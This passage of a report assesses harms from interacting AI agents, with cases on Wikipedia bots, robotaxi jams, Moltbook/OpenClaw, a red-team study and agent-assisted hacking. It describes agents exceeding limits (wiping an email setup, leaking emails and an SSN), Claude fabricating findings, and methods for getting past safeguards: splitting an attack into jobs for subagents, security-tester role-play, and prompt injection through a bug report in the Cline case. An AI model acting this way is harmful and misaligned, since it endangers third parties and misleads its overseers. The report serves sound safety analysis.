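The interactions in the translation loop were not recorded, but even a complete record, like the one for Wikipedia's bots, may not reveal whether anyone was harmed. Geiger and Halfaker could not find a general way to tell conflict from routine work using only the data attached to each edit, so they had to find out what each kind of edit was for. The same caution applies to LLM agents that keep replying to each other, since a long exchange may be harmless.

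On one Wikipedia page, bots ask administrators to deal with vandals, and other bots remove the requests once an administrator has handled them. Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 reverts between bots on that page, almost 140 times as many as in the fight between AnomieBOT and CyberBot II. The count makes the page look worse, but the page was working as intended, whereas CyberBot II was deleting parts of references.

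## Robotaxis that blocked streets together

The fights between Wikipedia's bots mostly wasted volunteers' time. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, can do more harm because they can block ambulances and buses. In 2024, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, kept setting off each other's horns in a San Francisco parking lot. In 2022 and again in 2025, many robotaxis with the same software stopped at about the same time and blocked streets in the city.

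### The cars on Gough Street

Around midnight on 28 June 2022, Calvin Hu stopped at a junction behind two driverless cars owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A third was in the next lane. None of them moved when the light turned green, and by then several more had stopped behind Hu. According to WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), Hu escaped by driving over the kerb in the middle of the road. Another driver and a bus for disabled passengers were also stuck there.

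Estimates of the number of cars vary. The City and County of San Francisco, in *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023), reported that 13 cars blocked several lanes and that moving them by hand took hours. An eyewitness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) saw as many as 20 cars stopped for about two hours. According to internal messages seen by WIRED, nearly 60 cars across the city were affected over 90 minutes, after they lost contact with a Cruise server. Cruise's public statement, reprinted by The Drive, mentioned only an issue that "caused some of our vehicles to cluster together".

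Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes on 18 May. During that time, its staff could not see where the cars were or steer them to the side of the road. Cruise said the cars could still pull over using a fallback system.

The June jam has a mixed result on the interaction test. Each car would probably have stopped even if it had been the only one in the city, because it would still have lost its connection to the server. But drivers can usually get round a single stopped car on a wide street, and the 13 cars on Gough Street left them no way through. Unlike Knight Capital's faulty servers, the cars together caused a problem that none could have caused alone, so the jam counts as a correlated failure. Someone could still object that only one central server failed.

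Between late May and December 2022, the city received 92 reports of robotaxis stopping in traffic, mostly Cruise's. In 15% of cases, groups of Cruise cars blocked several lanes and directions, the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, wrote in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023). The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, later investigated Cruise's stopped cars. None of the stops it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024).

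### Horns at four in the morning

Waymo's cars wait between rides in a parking lot at 2nd and Harrison streets, next to several apartment buildings. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that on 28 July 2024 the empty cars began honking at each other there, day and night.

The cars honk when an object or another car gets too close, as Kothari (2024) explained in *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other*. This is sensible on a street, where a honk may stop a driver from reversing into a robotaxi. In a lot full of robotaxis, the cars honk almost entirely at each other. Futurism described footage of some cars pulling into spaces while others tried to pull out and a group tried to get past, all slowing to a crawl. A car that stops for another gets in the way of a third, which may then react too.

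This case clearly meets the interaction test, because a car alone in the lot would have had almost nothing to honk at. It is also a clear example of miscoordination, since the cars had one owner and the same goal, and honking at one another helped none of them. The harm was small. Residents lost sleep, some for weeks. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its cars "may briefly honk" in its parking lots and that it was working on a fix. The honking continued after at least two software updates.

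### The power cut of 20 December 2025

The most serious of the three events began with a fire at an electrical substation, which cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but they sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to cross, and they wait until someone answers.

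Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, describe what happened next. Waymo (2026) submitted one. The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on fire, police and emergency dispatch records.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble |
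| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 5:00 | Requests for remote help rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, but a disabled Waymo stops it on the way and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
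| 6:00–8:00 | Reports to the city about robotaxis reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not go on without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to collect it. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, since the count can include cars that were stuck in traffic. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

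The cars seem to have worked as designed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the requests had worked well in smaller outages.

Some invented numbers show why the trouble could start so suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, or even 19, hardly anybody waits long. At 24, four more cars join the queue every minute, and after half an hour 120 cars are waiting. In general, if *r* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *c*, then once *r* is larger than *c*:

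wait for a new request after *t* minutes = (*r* − *c*) × *t* / *c*

In the example, a car waits 4 × 30 / 20, or six minutes, at a junction. An increase in requests of about a quarter, from 19 to 24, is enough for a service that had almost no delay to start blocking streets.

The real queue may have been worse than this, because stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed this out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If one car is stuck behind another and staff answer the rear car's request first, it still can't move until the car in front does. Smith suggested that a company that treats each car as independent may find this kind of jam hard to clear. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but has not said in what order its staff answered requests.

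A lone Waymo in the blackout would probably have received a prompt answer to its request and driven on, so the long waits pass the interaction test. The afternoon is fairly good evidence for this. By Waymo's account, the same cars crossed junctions with unlit signals for about five hours without notable trouble, and the long waits began only when too many cars sent requests at once. It was also getting dark by five, which may have lowered the cars' confidence and led them to send requests more often, but they still would not have waited long if the staff had been free.

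### Why one stopped car is different from many

Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and each gets stuck for ten minutes once every 100 days. If they get stuck independently, there are about eight stops a day, and seldom two at once. Now suppose they share a weakness, and a single event in those 100 days stops all 800 for the same ten minutes. Each car's record and the total time lost are the same, but the city now has 99 days without trouble and one on which hundreds of junctions are blocked. Testing cars one at a time cannot reveal this difference, and testing copies of a language model one at a time cannot reveal whether they would misbehave together.

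Stopped robotaxis do more harm when many stop at once, partly because other drivers can't get around them. The company can also run short of help, because it hires only enough remote staff and recovery crews for its usual number of stuck cars. Waymo told city supervisors that a surge in requests on 20 December had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services, according to an official summary by the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Dispatchers trying to get cars moved called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line.

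Finally, an event that stops the cars may also cause emergencies elsewhere in the city. On the day of the power cut, San Francisco's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than usual, and the fire department received 58% more. Firefighters had to rescue people from lifts while robotaxis were blocking the roads.

Each of the three fire department cases involved a single stopped Waymo, so a case passes the interaction test only if other cars delayed getting that Waymo moved. The car at the substation was in the way at 2:20, long before the surge in requests, so that case was probably a failure of one car. The ambulance and the fire crew on Grant Avenue were blocked while the remote staff were overloaded and the hotline was slow, so other cars very likely lengthened both delays. The city's records do not show why either of those two Waymos had stopped, so this remains a judgement.

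### Recorded harms and feared ones

The city found 42 separate reports of incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 mentioned several cars. In seven cases, stopped Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. The SFMTA thinks the true numbers were higher because staff were too busy to file reports. It also says the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

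Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city had records of at least four. Waymo's representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo has kept the location and duration of each stop confidential, so the city cannot check how many cars stopped near a fire station or hospital.

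The 40-minute ambulance delay is the most serious consequence on record. Neither filing mentions a death or injury caused by a stopped robotaxi, or what happened to the person waiting for the ambulance. Delays to emergency crews and bus passengers are therefore observed harms, while deaths from such delays are still hypothetical.

The larger fear is that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency vehicles during an earthquake or a great fire, a scenario described in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Nothing on that scale has happened, but the city did foresee a smaller failure. In August 2023 it told the federal regulator that Cruise's cars would be a problem if they could not keep driving through power cuts and failures of traffic lights and mobile networks. A little over two years later, a power cut stopped the fleet of a different company, Waymo.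 In an earthquake the mobile network might fail completely, and then no car could get an answer from remote staff.

### What the companies changed

Cruise told the federal regulator in March 2023 that it had made "technical and operational improvements" and had since seen no cluster on the scale of the one on Gough Street. In May, groups of eight or more Cruise cars caused trouble on two consecutive days, and another three blocked the entrance to a fire station. In August, ten stopped in the narrow streets of North Beach. Cruise first blamed a music festival more than four miles away for overloading the mobile network. It then blamed a pedestrian who had deliberately touched a car, but that does not obviously explain why cars had stopped on more than one street.

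After the power cut, Waymo added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark part of the city as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for help. Both changes should help in another power cut, but they address only one kind of request, and the cars still depend on the same remote staff when something else goes wrong. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in all. The city says Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

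After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, which lists no injuries. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that they blocked traffic for hours. In November, several Waymos stopped on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service in San Francisco, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Both incidents look like correlated failures, since many cars with the same software met the same conditions. The evidence that the number of cars made things worse is weaker than for the power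 cut, because no comparable record of requests and waiting times is public.

San Francisco wants the state to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans, with stricter requirements for larger fleets, and to test those plans in joint exercises with the city. Waymo told the regulator in January 2026 that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues that required new rules. By August the company was operating in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

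## Moltbook and other places where personal AI agents meet

Personal AI agents belong to many different people, whereas the robotaxis that blocked San Francisco's streets belonged to a few companies, each of which ran the same software on all its cars. Since early 2026, personal agents have been able to meet on Moltbook, a social media site meant only for agents. The best-documented harm there came from a database that the site had left open to anyone on the internet, although posts about escaping human control also attracted a great deal of attention.

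Moltbook developed around OpenClaw, a free program that runs an LLM agent on a person's computer and lets it use their accounts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the program was earlier called Clawdbot and Moltbot. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw works. A part of the program called the gateway stays connected to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. When the owner sends a message, the gateway adds the chat history, the tools the agent may use and any "skills" (add-ons for particular tasks), then passes everything to a language model. The agent can then answer, write code or run programs on the computer.

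OpenClaw agents can also act when nobody has written to them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues explain in *Agents of Chaos* that the gateway prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and that the agent can schedule further jobs for itself. It keeps its notes and instructions in files it can edit. On a personal computer, it can by default reach all the owner's files and passwords, so a mistake or a malicious message can do a lot of damage.

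Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, came up with the idea, according to Neowin. The site works like Reddit, but AI agents post, comment and vote in its forums on different topics. Meta soon bought it, according to a 10 March Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

### Who was behind the accounts

Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook listed 1.5 million registered agents within days of its launch and more than 1.6 million by 5 February. Shapira and colleagues put the total at 2.6 million in the first weeks.

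The security company Wiz gained access to Moltbook's database and found that the first 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because the site had no rate limit. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. One person may have registered a million accounts that never posted, while most owners had one agent each.

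Some of the accounts may not have been agents. Wiz found that people could post as "AI agents" by sending the site an ordinary web request, but it did not establish how often they did. Gal Nagli, who led the work, concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", as Fortune reported. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the database showed who owned the accounts but not who had written each post. An owner with 88 bots might have left them to post without direction.

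*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, a claim nobody could have checked.

### Did the agents answer each other?

Agents that only post and never reply are not really interacting. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined whether activity on Moltbook was social in the ordinary sense. Its results were consistent with a thin imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange. The paper leaves open the possibility that agents socialize in ways that look very different from ours.

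*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the number of interactions grew with the size of the site much as it does on human networks. But the pattern of connections was extreme by human standards, and the best-connected agents dealt mostly with poorly connected ones. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, so the posts that people outside the site saw were probably not representative of the rest.

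The lack of conversation makes a joint plot less likely, since agents would have to discuss one. It is weaker evidence against other dangers. For example, an agent can read a malicious post and act on it without replying, which would not show up in a count of replies.

### Rebellion, religion and an arrest list

The posts that worried people included talk of a new religion and of a desire to break free from "human enslavement", a phrase in TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster*. Nobody can establish who wrote most of these posts. An agent may have produced the text on its own or at its owner's request, or a person may have typed it. While the database was open, a stranger could also have rewritten someone else's post.

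One alarming post came from Ash, an agent that Shapira and colleagues were testing, so the events behind it are known. A researcher who was not Ash's owner told it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash wiped its email setup. The email survived on the provider's server.

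The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work", and that it could and would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". According to the logs, Ash had done something foolish because one person kept pushing it, and then wrote about it because its owner asked. Without that context, the post looks like the work of a rebellious machine.

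Another agent on Moltbook then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for "credential theft". The password was fictional, the arrest had no effect, and nobody was harmed. This is a rare documented case of one agent reacting to another on the site.

The same is true of the plotting and the religion, as far as anyone knows. No account of the site connects such posts to an attack, a loss or an injury. The interaction test can't be applied to them because it requires a harm. The idea that agents might one day organise against people on a site like Moltbook is still a hypothesis, and posts of uncertain authorship provide very little evidence for it.

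### The harms that were documented

Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. With that key, anyone could read the database and change it. It held about 4.75 million records, according to Neowin, including:

- 1.5 million login tokens, enough to impersonate any agent on the site
- more than 35,000 email addresses of owners
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys in plain text

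Someone who steals an OpenAI key can run up charges on its owner's account. SiliconANGLE reported that Moltbook fixed the vulnerability within hours of hearing from Wiz, but according to Neowin, Wiz could still alter posts after the first fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* quotes Nagli's warning that an attacker could have planted prompt injections in existing posts, where other agents would read them.

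Private data was exposed, but no public account shows that anyone except the researchers used it. The exposure also fails the interaction test, because the open database would have exposed users' email addresses even if their agents had never interacted. The OpenAI keys come closer to passing it, because they were in private messages that agents had sent each other, but the site's mistake still exposed them.

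*Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a report that attackers had used malicious OpenClaw add-ons, called skills, to distribute Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. The attackers were certainly trying to harm real people and very likely succeeded, though the number of victims is unknown. The attack needed only one agent and one malicious add-on, so it doesn't count as a harm from interacting agents either.

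### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* provides much better records of what OpenClaw agents do when they meet. For two weeks in February 2026, Shapira and colleagues let 20 AI researchers try to break six agents. Four of the agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions.

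OpenClaw's developers did not intend it to be used this way. For security, they advise that an agent serve one person and that strangers not have direct access to it through services like Discord. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow this advice.

The agents failed often, but many of the worst failures involved one agent and one person, and would have done the same damage if no other agents had been present. Ash gave a list of 124 emails to someone who was not its owner. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. A researcher copied the display name of Ash's owner, opened a new private chat with Ash, and got it to delete its memory files.

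Some cases did involve several agents. The study reports that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another and that agents passed on libellous claims. It also describes useful cooperation. One agent, Doug, had worked out how to download research papers and taught another, Mira, to do it on a machine with a different setup.

The researchers also made four deliberate attempts to trap agents in endless loops. An earlier apparent loop between Ash and Flux had alarmed their owner, who shut Flux down, but it turned out that a person had been prompting the two agents every few messages.

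| What the researcher asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ash should watch its files until they stopped changing | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| Ash should keep updating a file and checking whether it was up to date | Ash started two background programs with no end condition |
| Ash and Flux should compare notes | Flux took its own messages for those of a second Flux, and sorted out the confusion after about six minutes |
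| Ash and Flux should each reply to whatever the other posted | They talked for about an hour, then stopped on their own |

Only the last attempt produced a real conversation loop. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) said that the loop lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies charge. The corrected version says it lasted about an hour. Even 60,000 tokens would have cost less than a dollar at $15 per million, a typical price for text from a good model at the time.

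The conversation passes the interaction test almost by definition, because relaying messages takes more than one agent. But a person had ordered it, and it cost almost nothing. The programs with no end condition were arguably more troublesome, but Ash had started those alone.

### Why a live test is weaker than ordinary use

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had real email accounts and computers, which makes the study more convincing than a simulation. It is still weaker evidence than ordinary use would be, because the researchers wanted the agents to fail, gave them unusually wide permissions, and bore most of the consequences themselves. Shapira and colleagues point out that one example is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and that they were not trying to estimate how often it does.

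The agents were also not very independent. People started most of their actions, and the agents rarely used the checklist or scheduled jobs to pursue anything on their own, even when told to act autonomously. The study can't show whether ordinary owners would have less trouble because nobody is attacking their agents, or more because nobody is watching them.

The test has one big advantage over Moltbook, for which no comparable record exists. The researchers kept the logs, which are public, so other people can check the corrected account of the loop.

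The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, takes the same approach in its monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* covers what appears to be this study, along with other research. The OECD classifies it as a hazard rather than an incident because it reports no actual harm outside testing. The entry also mentions Moltmail, a service that lets agents manage digital identities and money by themselves. Agents that handle money could do more harm to each other's owners than agents that only chat, but the entry describes no such case.

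### The $47,000 conversation

In the most widely repeated story of a loop between LLM agents, a company had four agents researching market data. One asked another for help, the second asked for clarification, and they continued this exchange for 11 days until somebody noticed that the system had cost $47,000. If the story is true, this is a clear multi-agent harm, because the loop required at least two agents.

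The story comes from GetOnStack, a start-up that was developing a product to prevent this kind of failure. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* summarises the company's 2025 account and warns that the account is also a product pitch. No invoice, log or outside confirmation is known to be public.

GetOnStack's own numbers don't add up either. It gives weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which come to $25,658, or $21,342 less than the $47,000 total. A fifth week could explain the difference, but according to ZenML's summary the whole sum built up over four weeks. If the team stopped the 11-day loop at the end of week four, it started in week three, so something else must have caused the sevenfold increase in week two. The company also describes agents that reloaded entire sets of documents with every request, at $1,350 a day,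 which a single agent can do on its own.

The sum is not impossible. An agent normally sends the model the whole conversation again each time it replies, so costs grow much faster than the number of messages. If each message is *m* tokens long, then:

tokens read after *n* messages ≈ *m* × *n*² / 2

If two agents exchange 200-token messages and reread the whole conversation for each one, at $3 per million tokens read, ten messages cost about 3 cents, 100 cost $3, and 1,000 cost $300. The agents would have to spend about $178 an hour to reach $47,000 in 11 days. At one message every ten seconds, each message would have to include about 165,000 tokens of history. Some models in 2025 could read that much at once, but the loop would have had to run near their limits most of the time.

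### How the story became a case study

Tech Startups, a news site, picked up the story in November 2025. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, credits the original story to Teja Kusireddy and calls it "a real documented incident". Data Party THU, an account in the name of a data centre at Tsinghua University, republished GetOnStack's text as *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* and kept the first person, so a reader could easily conclude that the university had lost the money.

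In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia assures readers, "That number is real", and names only the original post and Tech Startups as sources. The article still adds details, such as one agent repeatedly asking another to "please clarify section 3.2". It ends by recommending a book on AI agents.

Researchers then began to use the story. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with it as an established fact. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) calls it "a real-world incident" and cites only Anhaia. The paper compares the bill with the $50 that a properly limited run should have cost. That figure seems to come from Anhaia's remark that a $50 cap would have stopped the loop.

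Chen and colleagues also print a few lines of code, which they present as the source code of the system that failed. The code has three agents, but GetOnStack's account has four. In the code, the checking agent always hands the work back to the analysing agent because the programmer left out an exit. In GetOnStack's account, two agents kept asking each other questions. The code illustrates a runaway loop well, but it is almost certainly a reconstruction. Someone who read only this paper would think that investigators had found the bug.

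GetOnStack's story shouldn't be graded as realised harm, because the dozen accounts of it all repeat one company's claim. None of this proves that the company made it up. There is better evidence for the general problem. Chen and colleagues' tool found 36 previously unknown bugs in open-source agent software, several of which were loops with no working limit. The projects' maintainers confirmed or fixed all 36.

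### Smaller bills with better records

For *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public bug trackers of 21 agent software projects and confirmed 63 publicly reported cases in which agents had spent more than they should have. The largest loss was about $2,150, less than a twentieth of the sum in GetOnStack's story. Khan warns that the collection can't show how common such losses are. It also leaves out closed products and anything companies kept to themselves, so larger losses may well have happened.

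*SPOQ* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, reports a typical small loss, in which one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anybody noticed. Tokita, in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill*, reports a far larger bill. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, ran up $1,305,088.81 in a month with about 100 coding agents. Tokita does not describe a loop or any other fault, so the bill may simply reflect the number of agents he ran.

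Most of the failures Khan describes, such as a program repeatedly retrying a step that can't succeed, need only one agent. Of the full catalogue's 110 entries, which include missing safeguards and feature requests, 11 concern agents that hand out work to subagents. In these cases, interaction can be the cause. For example, suppose a task has $10 left in its budget, and three subagents check the balance at the same moment before each starting an $8 job. Together they spend $24, although any one of them alone would have stayed within the budget.

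Khan reproduced this fault in an experiment. Subagents that could check a shared budget at the same time overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent when the program made them take turns. A limit on the number of steps would stop most conversation loops, and all eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared already offered one.

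## Hacking by teams of AI agents and attacks on other people's agents

Runaway agents mostly cost their owners money, but agents controlled by hackers can harm other people. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used teams of Claude agents to break into companies and government agencies. In early 2026, attackers also targeted other people's coding agents. Both kinds of attack had real victims, but it is much less clear that interaction between agents caused the harm, because people seem to have directed the attacks each time.

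### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported up to four and said that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic did not name the victims but said the US government was not among them.

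The hackers had built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After an operator entered a target, Claude divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to subagents. One might look for weak points while another tested stolen passwords or sorted stolen data. The program collected the results, tracked progress and started the next stage, while people made the main decisions.

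| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Picked the organisation |
| Surveying its systems | Nearly everything | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Worked for one to four hours | Spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving |
| Going further with stolen passwords | Tested which passwords worked where | Authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
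| Taking data | Worked for two to six hours | Spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of its requests. In a shorter summary, Anthropic wrote that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each attack. The 80 to 90% figure appears to leave out the work of building the program. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described that work as the hardest part and "human intensive". Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

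### What outside researchers doubted

Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said Anthropic had other evidence it could not share. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model when they could have used a private one, and suspected they wanted to be noticed.

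Other critics questioned how much Claude had contributed. Reports on hacking campaigns usually list indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers that let others check whether they were attacked too. Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic published none. Klein said Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

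They may not have got that much more. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work. Murray suggested this might explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. In its first summary, Anthropic also wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but it later corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second.

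Most of these critics doubted how important the AI was, and none showed that the intrusions had not happened. Anthropic could read the hackers' exchanges with Claude, so it was well placed to know what they had asked for. Those exchanges are weaker evidence of what happened inside the victims' networks, especially since Claude's progress reports were unreliable. The intrusions are best graded as realised, but nearly all the public evidence comes from one company.

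Later cases make the general picture more believable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who targeted about 50 organisations and routinely had a lead agent assign work to many subagents. A French-speaking activist working alone, also with subagents, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them linked to European politics. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several cases, and Microsoft had separately described a technique used in one of them, a Russian espionage operation.

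### Did the agents need each other?

Anderson counts the GTG-1002 campaign as a predicted multi-agent danger that came true, because dividing the work got it past Claude's safeguards. Suppose a burglar asks one person which houses on a street are empty, a second to copy a key, and a third to collect some boxes from an address. Each request might pass as ordinary, but anyone who heard all three would be suspicious. Similarly, by Anthropic's account, each job given to Claude's subagents looked legitimate on its own, and the subagents could not see the malicious purpose behind it. Anderson also cites research by Makins and co-authors in which monitoring each agent separately failed to catch attacks divided in this way.

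On the other reading, the safeguards failed because the attack was split into separate jobs, whether or not separate agents did them. A single agent given the same jobs in a series of fresh sessions would have known no more about the whole attack than the subagents did, and a monitor that checked one session at a time would have missed the pattern just as easily. People had also chosen the targets and approved the break-ins, so the harmful goal did not come from the group of agents. By contrast, no person had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

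Dividing the work may not have been the main trick. Anthropic's full report calls role-play "the key", since the hackers claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Such a cover story can fool a single agent. It presumably also had to fool the copy of Claude that planned the attack and handed out the jobs, because that copy saw far more of the attack than any subagent. A fair test would give Claude the same jobs together and separately, with and without the cover story, and count the refusals. The report includes no such comparison.

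Using many copies made the campaign faster, but copies that attack different targets at the same time do not need to interact. Anderson mentions an Anthropic experiment in which teams of agents found about as many software flaws as single agents did when both processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects real attacks to gain more from teamwork, partly because a team can do more before the defenders respond. That is plausible, but Anthropic's 2026 cases do not show a simple link between autonomy and damage. Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

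The GTG-1002 campaign harmed its victims, but there is little evidence that they would have been much safer if each Claude agent had worked alone. The campaign fits better as a case of people misusing one model many times than as a harm caused by agents interacting. It still exposed a weakness in safeguards that check each request separately, which matters however many agents receive the requests.

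### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is a coding agent that developers install on their computers. In December 2025, its makers added a Claude agent to their project on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent had permission to run commands. Adnan Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that an outsider could plant instructions in a report and get the agent to follow them, a technique called prompt injection. The agent could be made to run the outsider's code, which could eventually expose the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions.

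Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. After several more attempts brought no real answer, he published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. By then somebody else had apparently exploited the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the break-in to a bug report from 27 January, whose planted text copied tests that Khan had left in a public place. Cline tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one.

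On 17 February someone used the surviving credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the program for running personal agents. The release was available for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

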